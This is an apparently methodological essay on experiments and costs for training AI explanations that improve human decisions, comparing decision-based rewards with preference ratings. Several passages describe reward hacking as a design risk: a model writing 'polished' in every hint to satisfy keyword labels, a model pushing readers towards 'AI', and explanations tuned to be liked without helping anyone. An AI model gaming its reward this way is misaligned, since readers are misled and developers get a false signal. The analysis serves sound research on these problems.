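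If N decisions each have variance σ², a main effect compares two halves of the data, so its estimate has variance 2σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N. The interaction combines four groups of N/4 decisions, each contributing 4σ²/N, so its estimate has variance 16σ²/N. Detecting an interaction as large as a main effect therefore takes four times as many decisions, and detecting an interaction half as large takes 16 times as many.

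| Source's effect with the quotation | Source's effect without it | Interaction | Decisions to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 points | 10 points | 2,940 |
| 7.5 points | 2.5 points | 5 points | 11,760 |
| 6.25 points | 3.75 points | 2.5 points | 47,040 |

The average effect of the source is 5 points in every row. A study that can detect this average can therefore also detect that the source works only alongside a quotation, but it can't detect much subtler patterns. Six features form 15 pairs, and even if no pair interacts, there is about a 54% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level, so it is better to choose a few interactions to test in advance.

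A study that reports no interaction may be too small to detect one. In their 2025 experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two training methods (imitating successful conversations and selecting replies with a reward model) in a factorial design and found no significant interaction (p = 0.558). The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.4 points for the interaction, so it could still be as large as a point. That would be less than half the 2.3 points gained from the reward model but about three times the 0.3 points gained from imitation.

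The interaction most worth planning for is between the explanation and whether the AI is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after reading an AI's answer. The experiment randomised whether the AI's answer was correct, whether an explanation followed it, and whether it came with links to three sources. Each accuracy figure in the table is based on about 308 decisions.

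| AI's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Incorrect | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, while sources helped in both cases. If we weight the two cases equally, explanations raised accuracy by about 1 point, with a standard error of almost 2, and sources raised it by 6 points. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the same data would give gains of 5.7 points for explanations and 4.8 for sources. So the mix of cases determines which feature gets more credit. The questions were also unusually hard, because the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot answered correctly.

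### Features with more than two settings

Conjoint analysis, which market researchers use to find out what buyers value in a product, extends the factorial design to features with several settings. An explanation might state no confidence or a confidence of 60%, 75% or 90%, and its length and tone might vary as well. Six features with four settings each have 4,096 combinations, so most of them may never get a reader. The quantity of interest is the average marginal effect, which for 90% against 60% confidence is

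average over z of [p(90%, z) − p(60%, z)],

where z is a combination of settings for all the other features and p is recipient accuracy. If the researcher draws every setting independently at random, the estimate is simply the accuracy of everyone who saw "90%" minus the accuracy of everyone who saw "60%". Detecting a 5-point difference between two of four settings takes about 5,880 decisions in total, because each setting gets only a quarter of them.

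Ordinary conjoint studies often ask people to choose between two products side by side, which isn't possible when the outcome is a decision about a claim.

The average also depends on how often each z occurs in the study. Suppose stating a confidence only matters when the explanation lacks a source. If half of the explanations in the study lack a source, but only 10% of those written by the model in training do, the study's average is five times too large for that model. The researcher can avoid this by drawing each z about as often as the model uses it, or by reweighting the decisions afterwards to match the model's frequencies.

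All of these designs are harder to use with text because its properties rarely change one at a time. Adding a source makes an explanation longer, and making it sound more confident may remove a useful caveat. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's internal activations into many features that tend to match recognisable concepts, and strengthen one feature while the model writes. Other properties of the text change too, so the comparison needs an adjustment.

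To isolate a feature's effect, we can compare texts with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text. The embedding must capture the other properties that changed but not the feature itself. A detailed embedding captures the feature too, so texts with similar embeddings either all have it or all lack it, and there is nothing to compare. A crude embedding misses some of the other properties. Feldman and colleagues remove the information about the feature from the embedding and adjust for what remains. In partly simulated data, this gave much more accurate estimates than adjusting for the whole embedding, but it still needs to be tested with real readers. No adjustment can separate two features that always change together.

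### Learning from decisions people have already made

A developer with thousands of recorded decisions may prefer to analyse them instead of running a new experiment. The simplest method is to label each explanation's features and fit the regression

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + βₖfₖ + u_person + u_case,

where fⱼ is 1 if the explanation has feature j and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient βⱼ estimates the effect of feature j when the others stay the same. If the other features predict feature j with an R² of 0.8, estimating βⱼ as precisely takes 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times as many decisions as it would in a factorial design.

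The more serious problem is confounding, in which something else influences both an explanation's features and whether its readers are right. Shu and colleagues classified hints by keywords. Words such as "awkward" and "typo" marked a hint as pointing to a human author, while "polished" and "structured" marked it as pointing to an AI. On AI-written texts, readers were right 65.3% of the time with AI-focused hints and 37.3% of the time with human-focused hints.

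The researchers note that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hints. The models that wrote the hints had read the texts, so texts that looked artificial probably got more AI-focused hints, and readers may have recognised those texts anyway. Suppose readers recognise half of the AI-written texts 70% of the time and the other half 35% of the time, whatever the hints. If 80% of the easier texts and 20% of the harder ones get AI-focused hints, and the rest get human-focused ones, accuracy is 63% with AI-focused hints and 42% with human-focused ones, even though the hints have no effect.

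In this example, someone who knew only the text could predict about two thirds of readers' answers. But the predictor that Shu and colleagues fitted without the hints got only 60.8% right, barely better than always guessing "human". So the texts probably don't explain most of the 28-point gap, unless readers notice things the predictor doesn't capture.

It is also unclear how the researchers classified the hints. They report that 52.8% of the hint sets for AI-written texts used AI-focused words, but readers identified only 41.2% of AI-written texts correctly. If 52.8% of decisions followed AI-focused hints and 65.3% of those were right, only 14% of the remaining decisions would have been right. If there were just two kinds of hint sets, with accuracies of 65.3% and 37.3%, only about one decision in seven could have followed an AI-focused set. The two analyses probably used different definitions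 of "AI-focused".

The same data allow a better comparison because each text had two sets of hints. When one set is AI-focused and the other is human-focused, any gap between the two groups of readers can't come from the text. Even if only one set in seven is AI-focused, a few hundred texts should have one of each, enough to measure the gap to within about 4 points. The two sets could still differ in length or other ways.

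Even if the effect on AI-written texts is real, rewarding AI-focused hints would be a mistake. People given GPT-5.4's hints were right on 66% of human-written texts and 37% of AI-written ones, while people given Gemini 3.1's hints were right on 56% and 47%. Both average about 51.5%, so the two models' hints encouraged different answers but were about equally useful for telling the two kinds of text apart. An AI-focused hint helps only if an AI wrote the text, and a model rewarded for such hints would learn to push every reader towards "AI".

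The experiment with sources has a smaller example of confounding. Of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers, three contradicted themselves, and people who read those were more accurate than people who read consistent ones. This may be because readers noticed the contradictions, or because the three questions involved, about Brazil, body water and mammals, were easier.

### Finding the features to test

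Keyword lists only cover features that someone has thought of. A language model can suggest others by comparing explanations whose readers were mostly right with explanations whose readers were mostly wrong. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, use language models this way to find how a treatment changed the texts people wrote. They stress that researchers should test the suggestions on texts that weren't used to produce them, and that people should check whether the texts really differ in the suggested ways. Both precautions apply to explanations too, but neither removes confounding.

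*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a way to measure how complete such a list of features is by comparing predictions from the features with predictions from an unrestricted model. Giving Shu and colleagues' predictor the hints made it about 10 points more accurate. If giving it only ten named features of the hints made it 7 points more accurate, those features would account for about 70% of the gain.

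A decision predictor can also score parts of an explanation. The developer deletes one hint, runs the predictor again and records how much the predicted accuracy falls. If hints repeat each other, the developer can average each hint's contribution over every order in which the hints could be added, which gives its Shapley value. For six hints, this requires at most 64 predictions and no new readers.

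However, these scores measure how the predictor responds to a change in the hints, and it learned from hints that nobody had randomised. If models quote more from easy texts, the predictor may associate quotations with right answers. Deleting a quotation would then lower its prediction even if the quotation hadn't helped anyone. The shortened sets may also be unlike its training data, because removing a hint from a set of two leaves one, and HD-RL's instructions always asked for at least two. The scores are therefore most useful for choosing which features to randomise in an experiment.

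### Randomising instructions instead of words

Researchers can randomise the instructions to the model, which avoids some of the difficulty of editing text. In all three of their persuasion studies, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. One simply asked it to be as persuasive as possible. The others told it to provide facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to what other people think, draw out the person's views before arguing, appeal to their moral values, argue like a politician in a debate, or pick freely from these strategies.

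The prompt for facts and evidence shifted opinions by 2.29 points more than the basic prompt (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75), a gain of 27%. The next-best prompt gained 1.37 points, and the prompts for moral values and for drawing out people's views did worse than the basic one. The prompts were assigned at random, so they caused these differences, but the differences don't show which words in the conversations mattered.

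The researchers also counted the factual claims in each conversation. Prompts that led to more claims also persuaded people more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't randomize the number of claims. A model that tries to provide evidence may also sound more confident or address people's doubts more directly, and the 0.30 estimate would include those effects. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.76, but with only eight prompts per study, its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

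The prompt for facts also made the claims less accurate. In conversations with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this prompt and 78% with the others. To test whether false claims persuade people, Hackenburg and colleagues ran another randomised test, in which they told a large Llama model to make up information. It made more inaccurate claims but was not more persuasive. False claims therefore seem to be a side effect of making many claims. They matter more for decisions than for persuasion, because a false claim can lead a reader to the wrong answer, so a decision experiment might rank the eight prompts differently.

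### Choosing from a small menu of assistance

When a study compares only a few kinds of help, it collects many decisions for each, which may be enough data to learn when each kind works. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), people chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person. The AI could offer no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation.

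The researchers collected data from 142 people, who each made 24 decisions with randomly chosen kinds of help. They divided these decisions into 64 states, according to the person's knowledge and liking for effortful thinking, the concept in question, and whether the AI was right. To maximise accuracy, their algorithm in effect picked the kind of help with the highest average accuracy in each state. The 3,408 decisions give only about 13 for each combination of state and help, so each average has a standard error of about 13 points, and many of the algorithm's choices must have been due to luck.

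The policy still worked. In an experiment with 316 people, those who got the help it chose were more accurate than those who always got a recommendation and an explanation. In a second experiment with 964 people, it also beat always giving an explanation alone and choosing the help at random. Much of the gain probably came from the simple rule of giving advice when the AI was right and mostly withholding it when the AI was wrong. The data contain enough decisions to learn that rule, but a real system doesn't know when its AI is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the set-up is unrealistic. A real system would have to estimate the AI's uncertainty, and the gain would probably be smaller.

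The researchers also tried to reward learning, which is harder because the test answers that measure it come later. During data collection, each participant got only one kind of help per concept in each block, so the researchers could credit later test answers about a concept to that help. The policy trained to improve learning beat the policy trained to improve accuracy only among people who dislike effortful thinking, and only in the first experiment.

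### Putting the credit back into training

Once an experiment has shown that a feature helps, the developer may not need reinforcement learning. If citing sources helps, telling the model to cite them may be enough, and the developer can test that instruction in a new experiment as easily as any other prompt.

Alternatively, a feature-level reward adds up the estimated effects of all the features an explanation has. But the model learns whatever satisfies the labels. With Shu and colleagues' keyword lists, for example, it could earn the reward for pointing to AI authorship by writing "polished" in every hint.

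HD-RL already contains one feature-level reward, a penalty of 0.001 per token. Under HD-RL's logarithmic reward, a 20-token hint has to raise predicted accuracy from 60% to about 61.2% to offset this penalty. The penalty discourages useless hints without anyone having to identify them.

Guo and colleagues reward ComplLLM's findings as a whole set, but before reinforcement learning they fine-tune the model on examples with the smallest set of findings that achieves the full improvement, which teaches it to leave out redundant ones. To decide which findings are too rare to keep, they use the threshold

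z²p(1 − p) / ε²,

where p is the share of positive cases, ε is the error they accept and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If 30% of cases are positive and the acceptable error is 10 points, a finding has to occur in about 80 cases. Labels can also be too broad. Two physicians who reviewed the medical version criticised a finding that combined the absence of two conditions, because only one of them was relevant to the heart problem.

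A span-level reward gives each hint or sentence its own score. People decide only after reading everything, so the scores have to come from a predictor that can handle incomplete explanations. The developer predicts accuracy after no hints, after one, after two and so on, and scores each hint by the change in predicted accuracy. If the predictions are 50%, 58%, 58%, 62% and 60%, the four hints get +8, 0, +4 and −2 points, which add up to the total gain of 10.

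A hint can affect later hints but not earlier ones, so its tokens should get its own credit plus the credit of all later hints. That gives the four hints 10, 2, 2 and −2, whereas a reward for the whole set would give each of them 10. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar for persuasion when they trained a predictor to estimate the final change in opinion from a conversation up to any given point. HD-RL's predictor was trained only on complete sets, so it would first need decisions from people who read partial ones.

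### When finer credit adds noise

If the reward is a single raw decision, splitting the credit between features barely helps. In the example with six features worth 5 points each, when we try to learn about one feature, the other five add 5 × 0.025² = 0.003 to the variance of the reward, which is 0.24 in total. Removing their influence perfectly would eliminate about 1% of the noise, and the rest is mostly chance in the decision itself.

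Crediting individual features of an explanation becomes useful when the estimates pool many decisions and the developer can reuse them for new explanations, but estimates for rare features are poor. The table shows the standard error of a feature's effect, assuming independent decisions at 60% accuracy. The figures in brackets show the reliability of the estimates if the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points.

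| Share of explanations with the feature | From 2,940 decisions | From 21,263 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 points (55%) | 0.7 points (90%) |
| 20% | 2.3 points (44%) | 0.8 points (85%) |
| 5% | 4.2 points (19%) | 1.5 points (63%) |
| 1% | 9.1 points (5%) | 3.4 points (26%) |

A developer with 21,263 decisions, about as many as Shu and colleagues collected, could estimate the effects of common features well. For features that appear in 1% of explanations, however, three quarters of the variation in the estimates would be noise. Like a decision predictor's errors, the errors in these estimates would not average out during training. Multiplying each estimate by its reliability, which shrinks it towards zero, limits the effect of these errors.

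Splitting one feature into two similar ones causes the same problem. Suppose that half of the explanations quote a phrase, half comment on word choice, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. Estimating both effects from 21,263 decisions raises the standard error of each from 0.7 to 1.5 points. Leaving out word choice keeps the standard error for quoting at 0.7 but adds 90% of the effect of word choice to the estimate for quoting. On balance, this estimate is better if the true effect of word choice is smaller than 1.5 points, its standard error when both effects are estimated.

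A developer can collect better data for this at little extra cost. Checking a predictor against real readers already takes around 2,300 decisions. If the developer randomly leaves out each common kind of hint half the time, those decisions also measure the effect of each kind, with a standard error of about 2 points and without the confounding in the original data. Half of the readers won't see any given kind of hint, so the predictor has to score the shortened sets that people saw.

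## What decisions cost compared with preference ratings

Checking a predictor against 2,300 new decisions costs roughly $350 to $1,800 if crowd workers make them. One decision usually costs less than one preference rating, because a recipient reads one explanation and a rater reads two, but a comparison needs so many decisions that the total becomes expensive.

### The price of one decision and one rating

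Most of the cost is reading time. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 30 seconds to read a 20-word claim and a 100-word explanation, and perhaps 15 more to decide, for a total of 45 seconds. The same person takes about 70 seconds to rate two such explanations side by side. Consent and instructions take around two minutes, which adds 6 seconds per item in a 20-item session.

According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, researchers must pay participants at least $8 an hour, and Prolific recommends $12. It adds a fee of 42.9% for companies and 33.3% for academics, on both basic pay and bonuses. It charges nothing for people who leave early or run out of time. Researchers can't save money by underestimating how long an explanation takes to read, because Prolific calculates hourly pay from the median time participants took. CloudResearch, a competitor, has a minimum of $7.50 an hour,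 suggests $10 for fast data collection, and charges a fee of 25% for academics and 40% for others.

Older price estimates are often based on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where tasks typically paid a few cents. The service closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to a notice on its *Pricing* page. It may not have been cheap for decision studies anyway. Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026) cites a 2023 Swiss study in which up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models to complete tasks. If 46% of recipients used AI models and ignored the explanation, a study would need about 3.4 times as many decisions.

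Experts cost much more, and the public figures come mostly from recruiters. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train AI systems, claims on its website to pay an average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Its *Expert Model Trainer* listing offers $50 to $140. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* (2026) puts the average for all AI trainers, including those who do basic labelling, at about $31. The blogger gadallon, in *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, quotes listings of $60 to $80 an hour for biology PhDs, $150 for finance experts, and $200 for physicians who answer a 30-to-45-minute survey.

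The table turns these rates into prices. All the times are assumptions.

| | Crowd, low | Crowd, high | Experts, low | Experts, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the case and in each explanation | 20 and 100 | 60 and 360 | 60 and 360 | 1,200 and 240 |
| Pay per hour | $8 | $12 | $50 | $200 |
| Time for one decision | 45 seconds | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |
| **One usable decision** | $0.15 | $0.78 | $2.50 | $34 |
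| Time for one rating | 70 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| **One usable rating** | $0.23 | $1.17 | $4.30 | $39 |

The high crowd price for a decision starts at 42 cents, which covers two minutes of work and a share of the instructions at $12 an hour. A 10-cent bonus for each correct answer adds 6 cents, because about 62% of answers are correct. The company fee brings the total to 69 cents. If 12% of people fail the quality checks, as Jordan and colleagues found on Lucid, each usable decision costs 78 cents. The low crowd price assumes the academic fee, no bonus and 1% exclusions. Ratings never carry a bonus because they have no correct answer. The expert prices use Prolific's company fee in place of Mercor's margin, which Mercor's listings don't show.

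The outcome can also take much longer to produce than a quick preference rating. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations lasted 9 minutes on average. At $12 an hour plus the academic fee, each conversation would have cost $2.40, and the 56,283 used for their reward model would have cost about $135,000.

### What one comparison costs

If 70% of people prefer one of two explanations, about 47 ratings are enough to detect that preference with 80% power. Detecting that the same explanation raises recipients' accuracy from 60% to 65% takes about 2,940 independent decisions, as calculated earlier.

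| | 47 ratings | 2,940 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd, low | $11, 1 hour of work | $450, 42 hours |
| Crowd, high | $55, 3 hours | $2,300, 117 hours |
| Experts, low | $200, 3 hours | $7,350, 103 hours |
| Experts, high | $1,800, 6 hours | $99,000, 348 hours |

The decisions cost about 35 to 55 times as much as preference ratings. These prices assume that every participant judges 20 different cases in a session, so the developer compares 20 pairs of explanations at once. A developer who wants to compare only one pair must pay for instructions with every decision, which raises the lowest price from $450 to about $1,450.

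The figure of 47 ratings assumes a clear preference. If only 60% of people prefer the better-liked explanation, detecting the preference takes about 190 ratings, and if 55% do, about 780. At 55%, decisions cost only about two and a half times as much as ratings. Ranking whole systems also takes more than 47 ratings. When Anand and colleagues ranked seven speech systems, the ranking became stable with about 100 listeners, who averaged 63 comparisons each, or 6,300 ratings in total. At the crowd prices above, those would cost $1,400 to $7,400. Even with 200 listeners, a stable ranking took about 1,000 different sentences, so preference studies need many cases too.

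Comparing two explanation systems by the decisions people make costs less than the table suggests, because each person can judge many cases under both systems. The design from the earlier section, with 200 people making 20 decisions each, costs $600 to $3,100 with crowd workers and $10,000 to $135,000 with experts.

### Fresh readers and correct answers

Each person can judge a claim only once, so every comparison uses up readers for that claim, which the hourly rate doesn't reflect. With crowd workers, this mostly makes collection slower. HD-RL's volunteers made about 174 decisions a day. At that pace, 2,940 decisions take 17 days, whereas 47 people could finish the ratings in an afternoon.

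Studies that use experts can run out of new readers, whatever their budget. One of the projects that gadallon describes recruited 455 finance experts, a large number for expert work. If all of them judged the same case, half with each explanation, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 12 points or more. Detecting a 5-point gap would take more than six times as many experts.

A decision-based reward also needs a correct answer for every case, which a preference rating does not. The answer is sometimes free, as it was for Shu and colleagues, who already knew who had written each text. In medicine or law, experts may have to decide the answer. If three experts at $100 an hour each spend ten minutes on a case, each answer costs about $71.50 with a 43% fee. At that rate, 500 cases cost about $36,000, more than ten times what crowd workers would charge for all the decisions. The developer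 can reuse the answers for later versions of the system, but has to find new readers each time.

For explanations of long records, a rating costs close to what a decision costs, because raters and decision-makers both have to read the record. For short claims, a rating costs about 50% more than a decision, because the second explanation makes up much of what the rater reads.

### What developers pay for preference data

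Developers rarely buy ratings as simple as the ones priced above. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the few public datasets that document how people made the ratings. Annotators from the labelling company Scale AI read a prompt and two replies, and scored each reply for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. They also chose one of six grades of preference or rejected both replies, and explained their choice in writing. Three to five annotators did this for every pair.

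Wang and colleagues then dropped the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement and the 22% with no overall preference, which left 7,118 pairs. They must have started with about 10,100 pairs and 30,000 to 51,000 annotations, so each pair they kept took four to seven annotations. They don't report a price. If an annotation took ten minutes at $31 an hour, plus a 43% fee, it cost about $7.40, and each remaining pair cost $32 to $53. The same money would pay for 40 to 350 crowd decisions.

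Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives an example of a smaller contract with a data supplier, which costs about $500,000 and delivers preference data in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. They also have to book annotators weeks ahead, and the data work best when the replies come from a recent version of the model in training. Demand for preference data is still strong. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that Arena, a company that ranks models by people's votes, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within eight months of launching its service for businesses.

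At the high crowd price, $500,000 would buy about 640,000 decisions, 30 times as many as HD-RL used. So a team that can afford professional preference data can probably afford decisions on a task that ordinary people can do. For a task that only physicians can do, the same money would buy about 15,000 decisions at the highest expert price, fewer than HD-RL needed.

### How noisy preference ratings are

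Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. They weighted each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing "much better" with "much worse" counted far more than confusing "better" with "slightly better". The raw annotations had a kappa of 0.489.

With these weights, kappa is close to the reliability of one rating, which is the share of the rating's variance that comes from real differences between the pairs of replies. That share is about half, compared with about 1% for a single decision when explanations of a case differ by 5 points. One rating therefore measures liking about as reliably as 92 decisions measure accuracy. The average of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.74, which would take about 280 decisions to match. The comparison somewhat favors ratings, because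 the replies in the dataset probably differed more than explanations by a single model do.

Wang and colleagues raised kappa to 0.843 by keeping the three most similar annotations of each pair and removing pairs on which even those three were far apart. Dropping the pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.878. These figures are weak evidence of accuracy, because discarding the annotations that disagree raises agreement even if the remaining ones are wrong. If five annotators answered −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, on a scale where negative numbers favour the first reply, the procedure would keep 1, 2 and 2 and treat the annotators as agreeing that the second reply is better. Similarly, if two of five readers find an explanation confusing, the procedure can discard those two, whom a decision-based reward would count.

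This kind of noise did affect training, though. Wang and colleagues report that reward models trained on three older preference datasets got less than 60% right on a set of hard comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. A model trained on the more carefully collected HelpSteer2 ratings got more than 80%.

Raters are also inconsistent with themselves. According to Lambert's lecture, preferences change during and after labelling, depend on how the interface frames the choice, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. When Wang and colleagues' annotators gave two replies the same helpfulness score, they still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so the answer depends on the form of the question. Annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. This may be a bias towards whatever people read last, or stronger models may have written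 more of the second replies.

Other errors are systematic, so more ratings don't remove them. Lambert's chapter mentions raters who judge a reply by its opening, and raters who favour long replies, familiar formatting or agreement with their own opinions. If raters favour long explanations, collecting more ratings only measures that preference more precisely.

### Whether people decide better with explanations they like

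Two studies led by Zana Buçinca are the usual starting point. As Shu and colleagues summarise them, the 2020 study found that people's trust in different explanation styles and their preferences between them did not predict how well they performed on the same decisions. The 2021 study tested designs that make people think before they rely on the AI, and the most beneficial design got the least favourable ratings.

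Later results conflict on whether the explanations people like also improve their decisions. Training on human ratings raised evaluators' error rate in Wen and colleagues' experiments. But the best-liked explanations led to the most correct answers in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, and the explanations that learners rated highly helped new learners in the maths study by Williams and colleagues. HD-RL's comparison with preference training doesn't settle the question for human liking, because a language model supplied the preferences. All these results compare designs or training methods, so we can learn little from them about how often the better-liked of two explanations of the same claim by the same model also leads to more accurate decisions.

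Preference ratings and decisions can disagree for good reasons. A rater usually doesn't learn whether a claim is true, so a fluent argument for the wrong verdict can look as good as an argument for the right one. A rater who compares two explanations with opposite verdicts also knows that one of them must be wrong, while a recipient who reads only one can't see the conflict. And the preferred text only has to be better than the alternative, so it may itself be incorrect, as Lambert points out.

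Preferences can also give little weight to rare but serious errors. Anand and colleagues asked listeners which of two recordings they preferred overall and had them judge six separate qualities. The separate judgements predicted the overall preference 86% of the time, and expressiveness and clear pronunciation mattered most. Skipped or invented words mattered much less, probably because most of the systems made few such errors. But someone who has to act on a recording, such as by writing down a medicine dose, needs every word to be right.

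### When ratings beat decisions

Ratings have little noise but may measure the wrong thing, and decisions measure the right thing with a lot of noise. Let q be the chance that the explanation most people prefer is also the one after which more people decide correctly. If a set of ratings identifies the preferred explanation with probability s, choosing by ratings picks the explanation that leads to better decisions with probability

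qs + (1 − q)(1 − s).

The first term covers the case where the ratings find the true favourite and it is the better explanation. The second covers the case where the ratings pick the wrong favourite but that explanation is better. Collecting more ratings moves s towards 1, so the whole expression approaches q. If q is one half, the expression is one half for every s, so the ratings do no better than a coin flip however many are collected.

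Decisions have no such limit, so they outperform ratings once the budget is large enough. The table uses the low crowd prices and assumes two explanations with accuracies of 60% and 65%, with 70% of people preferring one of them.

| Budget for the pair | Decisions it buys | Chance that they pick the better explanation | Ratings win if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 7 | 55% | 59% |
| $10 | 66 | 66% | 66% |
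| $50 | 328 | 83% | 83% |
| $100 | 655 | 91% | 91% |

At the high crowd prices, each budget would have to be about five times as large. Ratings are better at $1 per pair even if q is only 60%, but at $100 per pair they are better only if people's preferences are almost always right.

In training, the developer doesn't have to get each pair right, because the model learns from features that many explanations share. Suppose ratings show that people like explanations with quotations, and the developer converts this liking into an expected gain in accuracy that is off by b percentage points. More ratings won't reduce b. With N decisions, half of them on explanations with quotations, the estimated effect on accuracy has a variance of 0.96/N. Decisions give the smaller squared error when

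N > 0.96 / b².

If b is 2 points, that takes 2,400 decisions, which cost $370 to $1,900 from crowd workers. If b is 1 point, it takes 9,600. Nobody has measured b, but an error of 2 points would be as large as the typical effect of a feature in the earlier examples. For lessons that apply across thousands of cases, decisions may be better value than ratings, even though they are useless for judging a single pair.

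### Ratings first, decisions for the finalists

A developer can use ratings to discard weak candidates and decisions to choose among the rest. In the earlier example, the 20 explanations of the Neptune claim have true accuracies with a standard deviation of 4 points around 60%, and the 1,000 decisions cost about $150 at the low price. For the same money, the developer can buy 100 side-by-side ratings, in which each explanation appears ten times, keep the five best-liked explanations, and buy 170 decisions for each.

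The table shows how far the chosen explanation's true accuracy lies above the average of the 20 explanations. The figures are approximate and assume that liking and accuracy both follow normal distributions. Under that assumption, a q of 67% corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between liking and accuracy.

| q | Ratings only | Decisions only | Ratings, then decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | −3.7 points | 3.7 points | 0.8 points |
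| 50% | 0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 58% | 1.8 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 67% | 3.7 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 75% | 5.2 | 3.7 | 5.7 |

The mixed plan beats decisions alone when q is above about 53%. If liking is unrelated to accuracy, the plan loses only 0.3 points because, although the five finalists are then a random selection, each gets more than three times as many decisions. It does badly only when people tend to prefer the explanations that mislead them, which seems most likely when the AI's verdict is wrong. A developer can reduce this loss by discarding fewer candidates, or by using the ratings only to remove explanations that people can't follow at all.

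### A small sample of decisions to check the ratings

A developer with too many pairs to collect decisions for each one can test the ratings as a whole with a single sample of decisions. Suppose the developer has two explanations for each of 1,000 claims. Collecting 47 ratings per pair costs $11,000 to $55,000, while measuring accuracy with 2,940 decisions per pair would cost $450,000 to $2.3 million. The developer can instead show some recipients the preferred explanation of each claim and others the rejected one, then compare the two groups' average accuracy over all the claims.

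If the two explanations of every claim are 5 points apart, the average gap between the groups is (2q − 1) × 5 points. At q = 80% the gap is 3 points, and detecting it takes about 8,250 independent decisions, which cost $1,300 to $6,500. At q = 50% the gap is zero. The check adds roughly an eighth to the cost of the ratings and tests whether they pick the better explanation more often than chance.

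The sample should include enough cases on which the AI is wrong. Explanations can help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong, as in the earlier experiment with factual questions. The average effect can then be positive even if the effect is negative on the cases that matter most. Measuring the effect separately for each kind of case, with the same precision, takes twice as many decisions.

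The check also becomes outdated. A q measured on explanations from the original model may be too high for the trained model, because training on ratings favours features that make people like an explanation without helping them. The developer should repeat the check during training, as with a decision predictor.

### Decisions from volunteers and from everyday use

HD-RL's 21,263 training decisions came from unpaid visitors to a website where people test whether they can spot AI-made media. Visitors could stop whenever they liked, and 5% of them made more than 25 decisions. At the crowd prices above, the same decisions would have cost between $3,200 and $17,000. Each text needed only about eight readers, so around 1,100 paid workers could have made all the decisions in sessions of 20, in far less than the four months the volunteers took. Recruiting volunteers therefore saved a fairly small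 sum and took much longer. It makes more sense for tasks people enjoy and for developers who already run a popular website.

Volunteers may also read more carefully than paid workers, or be unusually interested in the subject. Shu and colleagues collected no information about who their volunteers were. Paid workers sometimes do more than the minimum. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could leave after two exchanges with the model and still receive their fee, but they stayed for seven on average.

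Everyday product use is a larger source of data. Lambert describes products that already collect preferences from their users, through thumbs-up buttons or by showing two replies and recording which one the user chooses. Collecting decisions this way adds no reading time, because the users would read an explanation anyway. The product has to assign explanations at random and record what each user decides, and someone has to find out later whether the decision was right. This works for a forecast or a software fix, where the result is soon known, but less well for a loan, because a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

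The test also leads some users to make wrong decisions. If accuracy is 5 percentage points lower with one explanation than with the other, giving the worse one to 1,470 users produces about 74 extra wrong decisions. These errors hardly matter when people are guessing who wrote a Reddit post, but they would be a serious objection to running the same test on patients' diagnoses.
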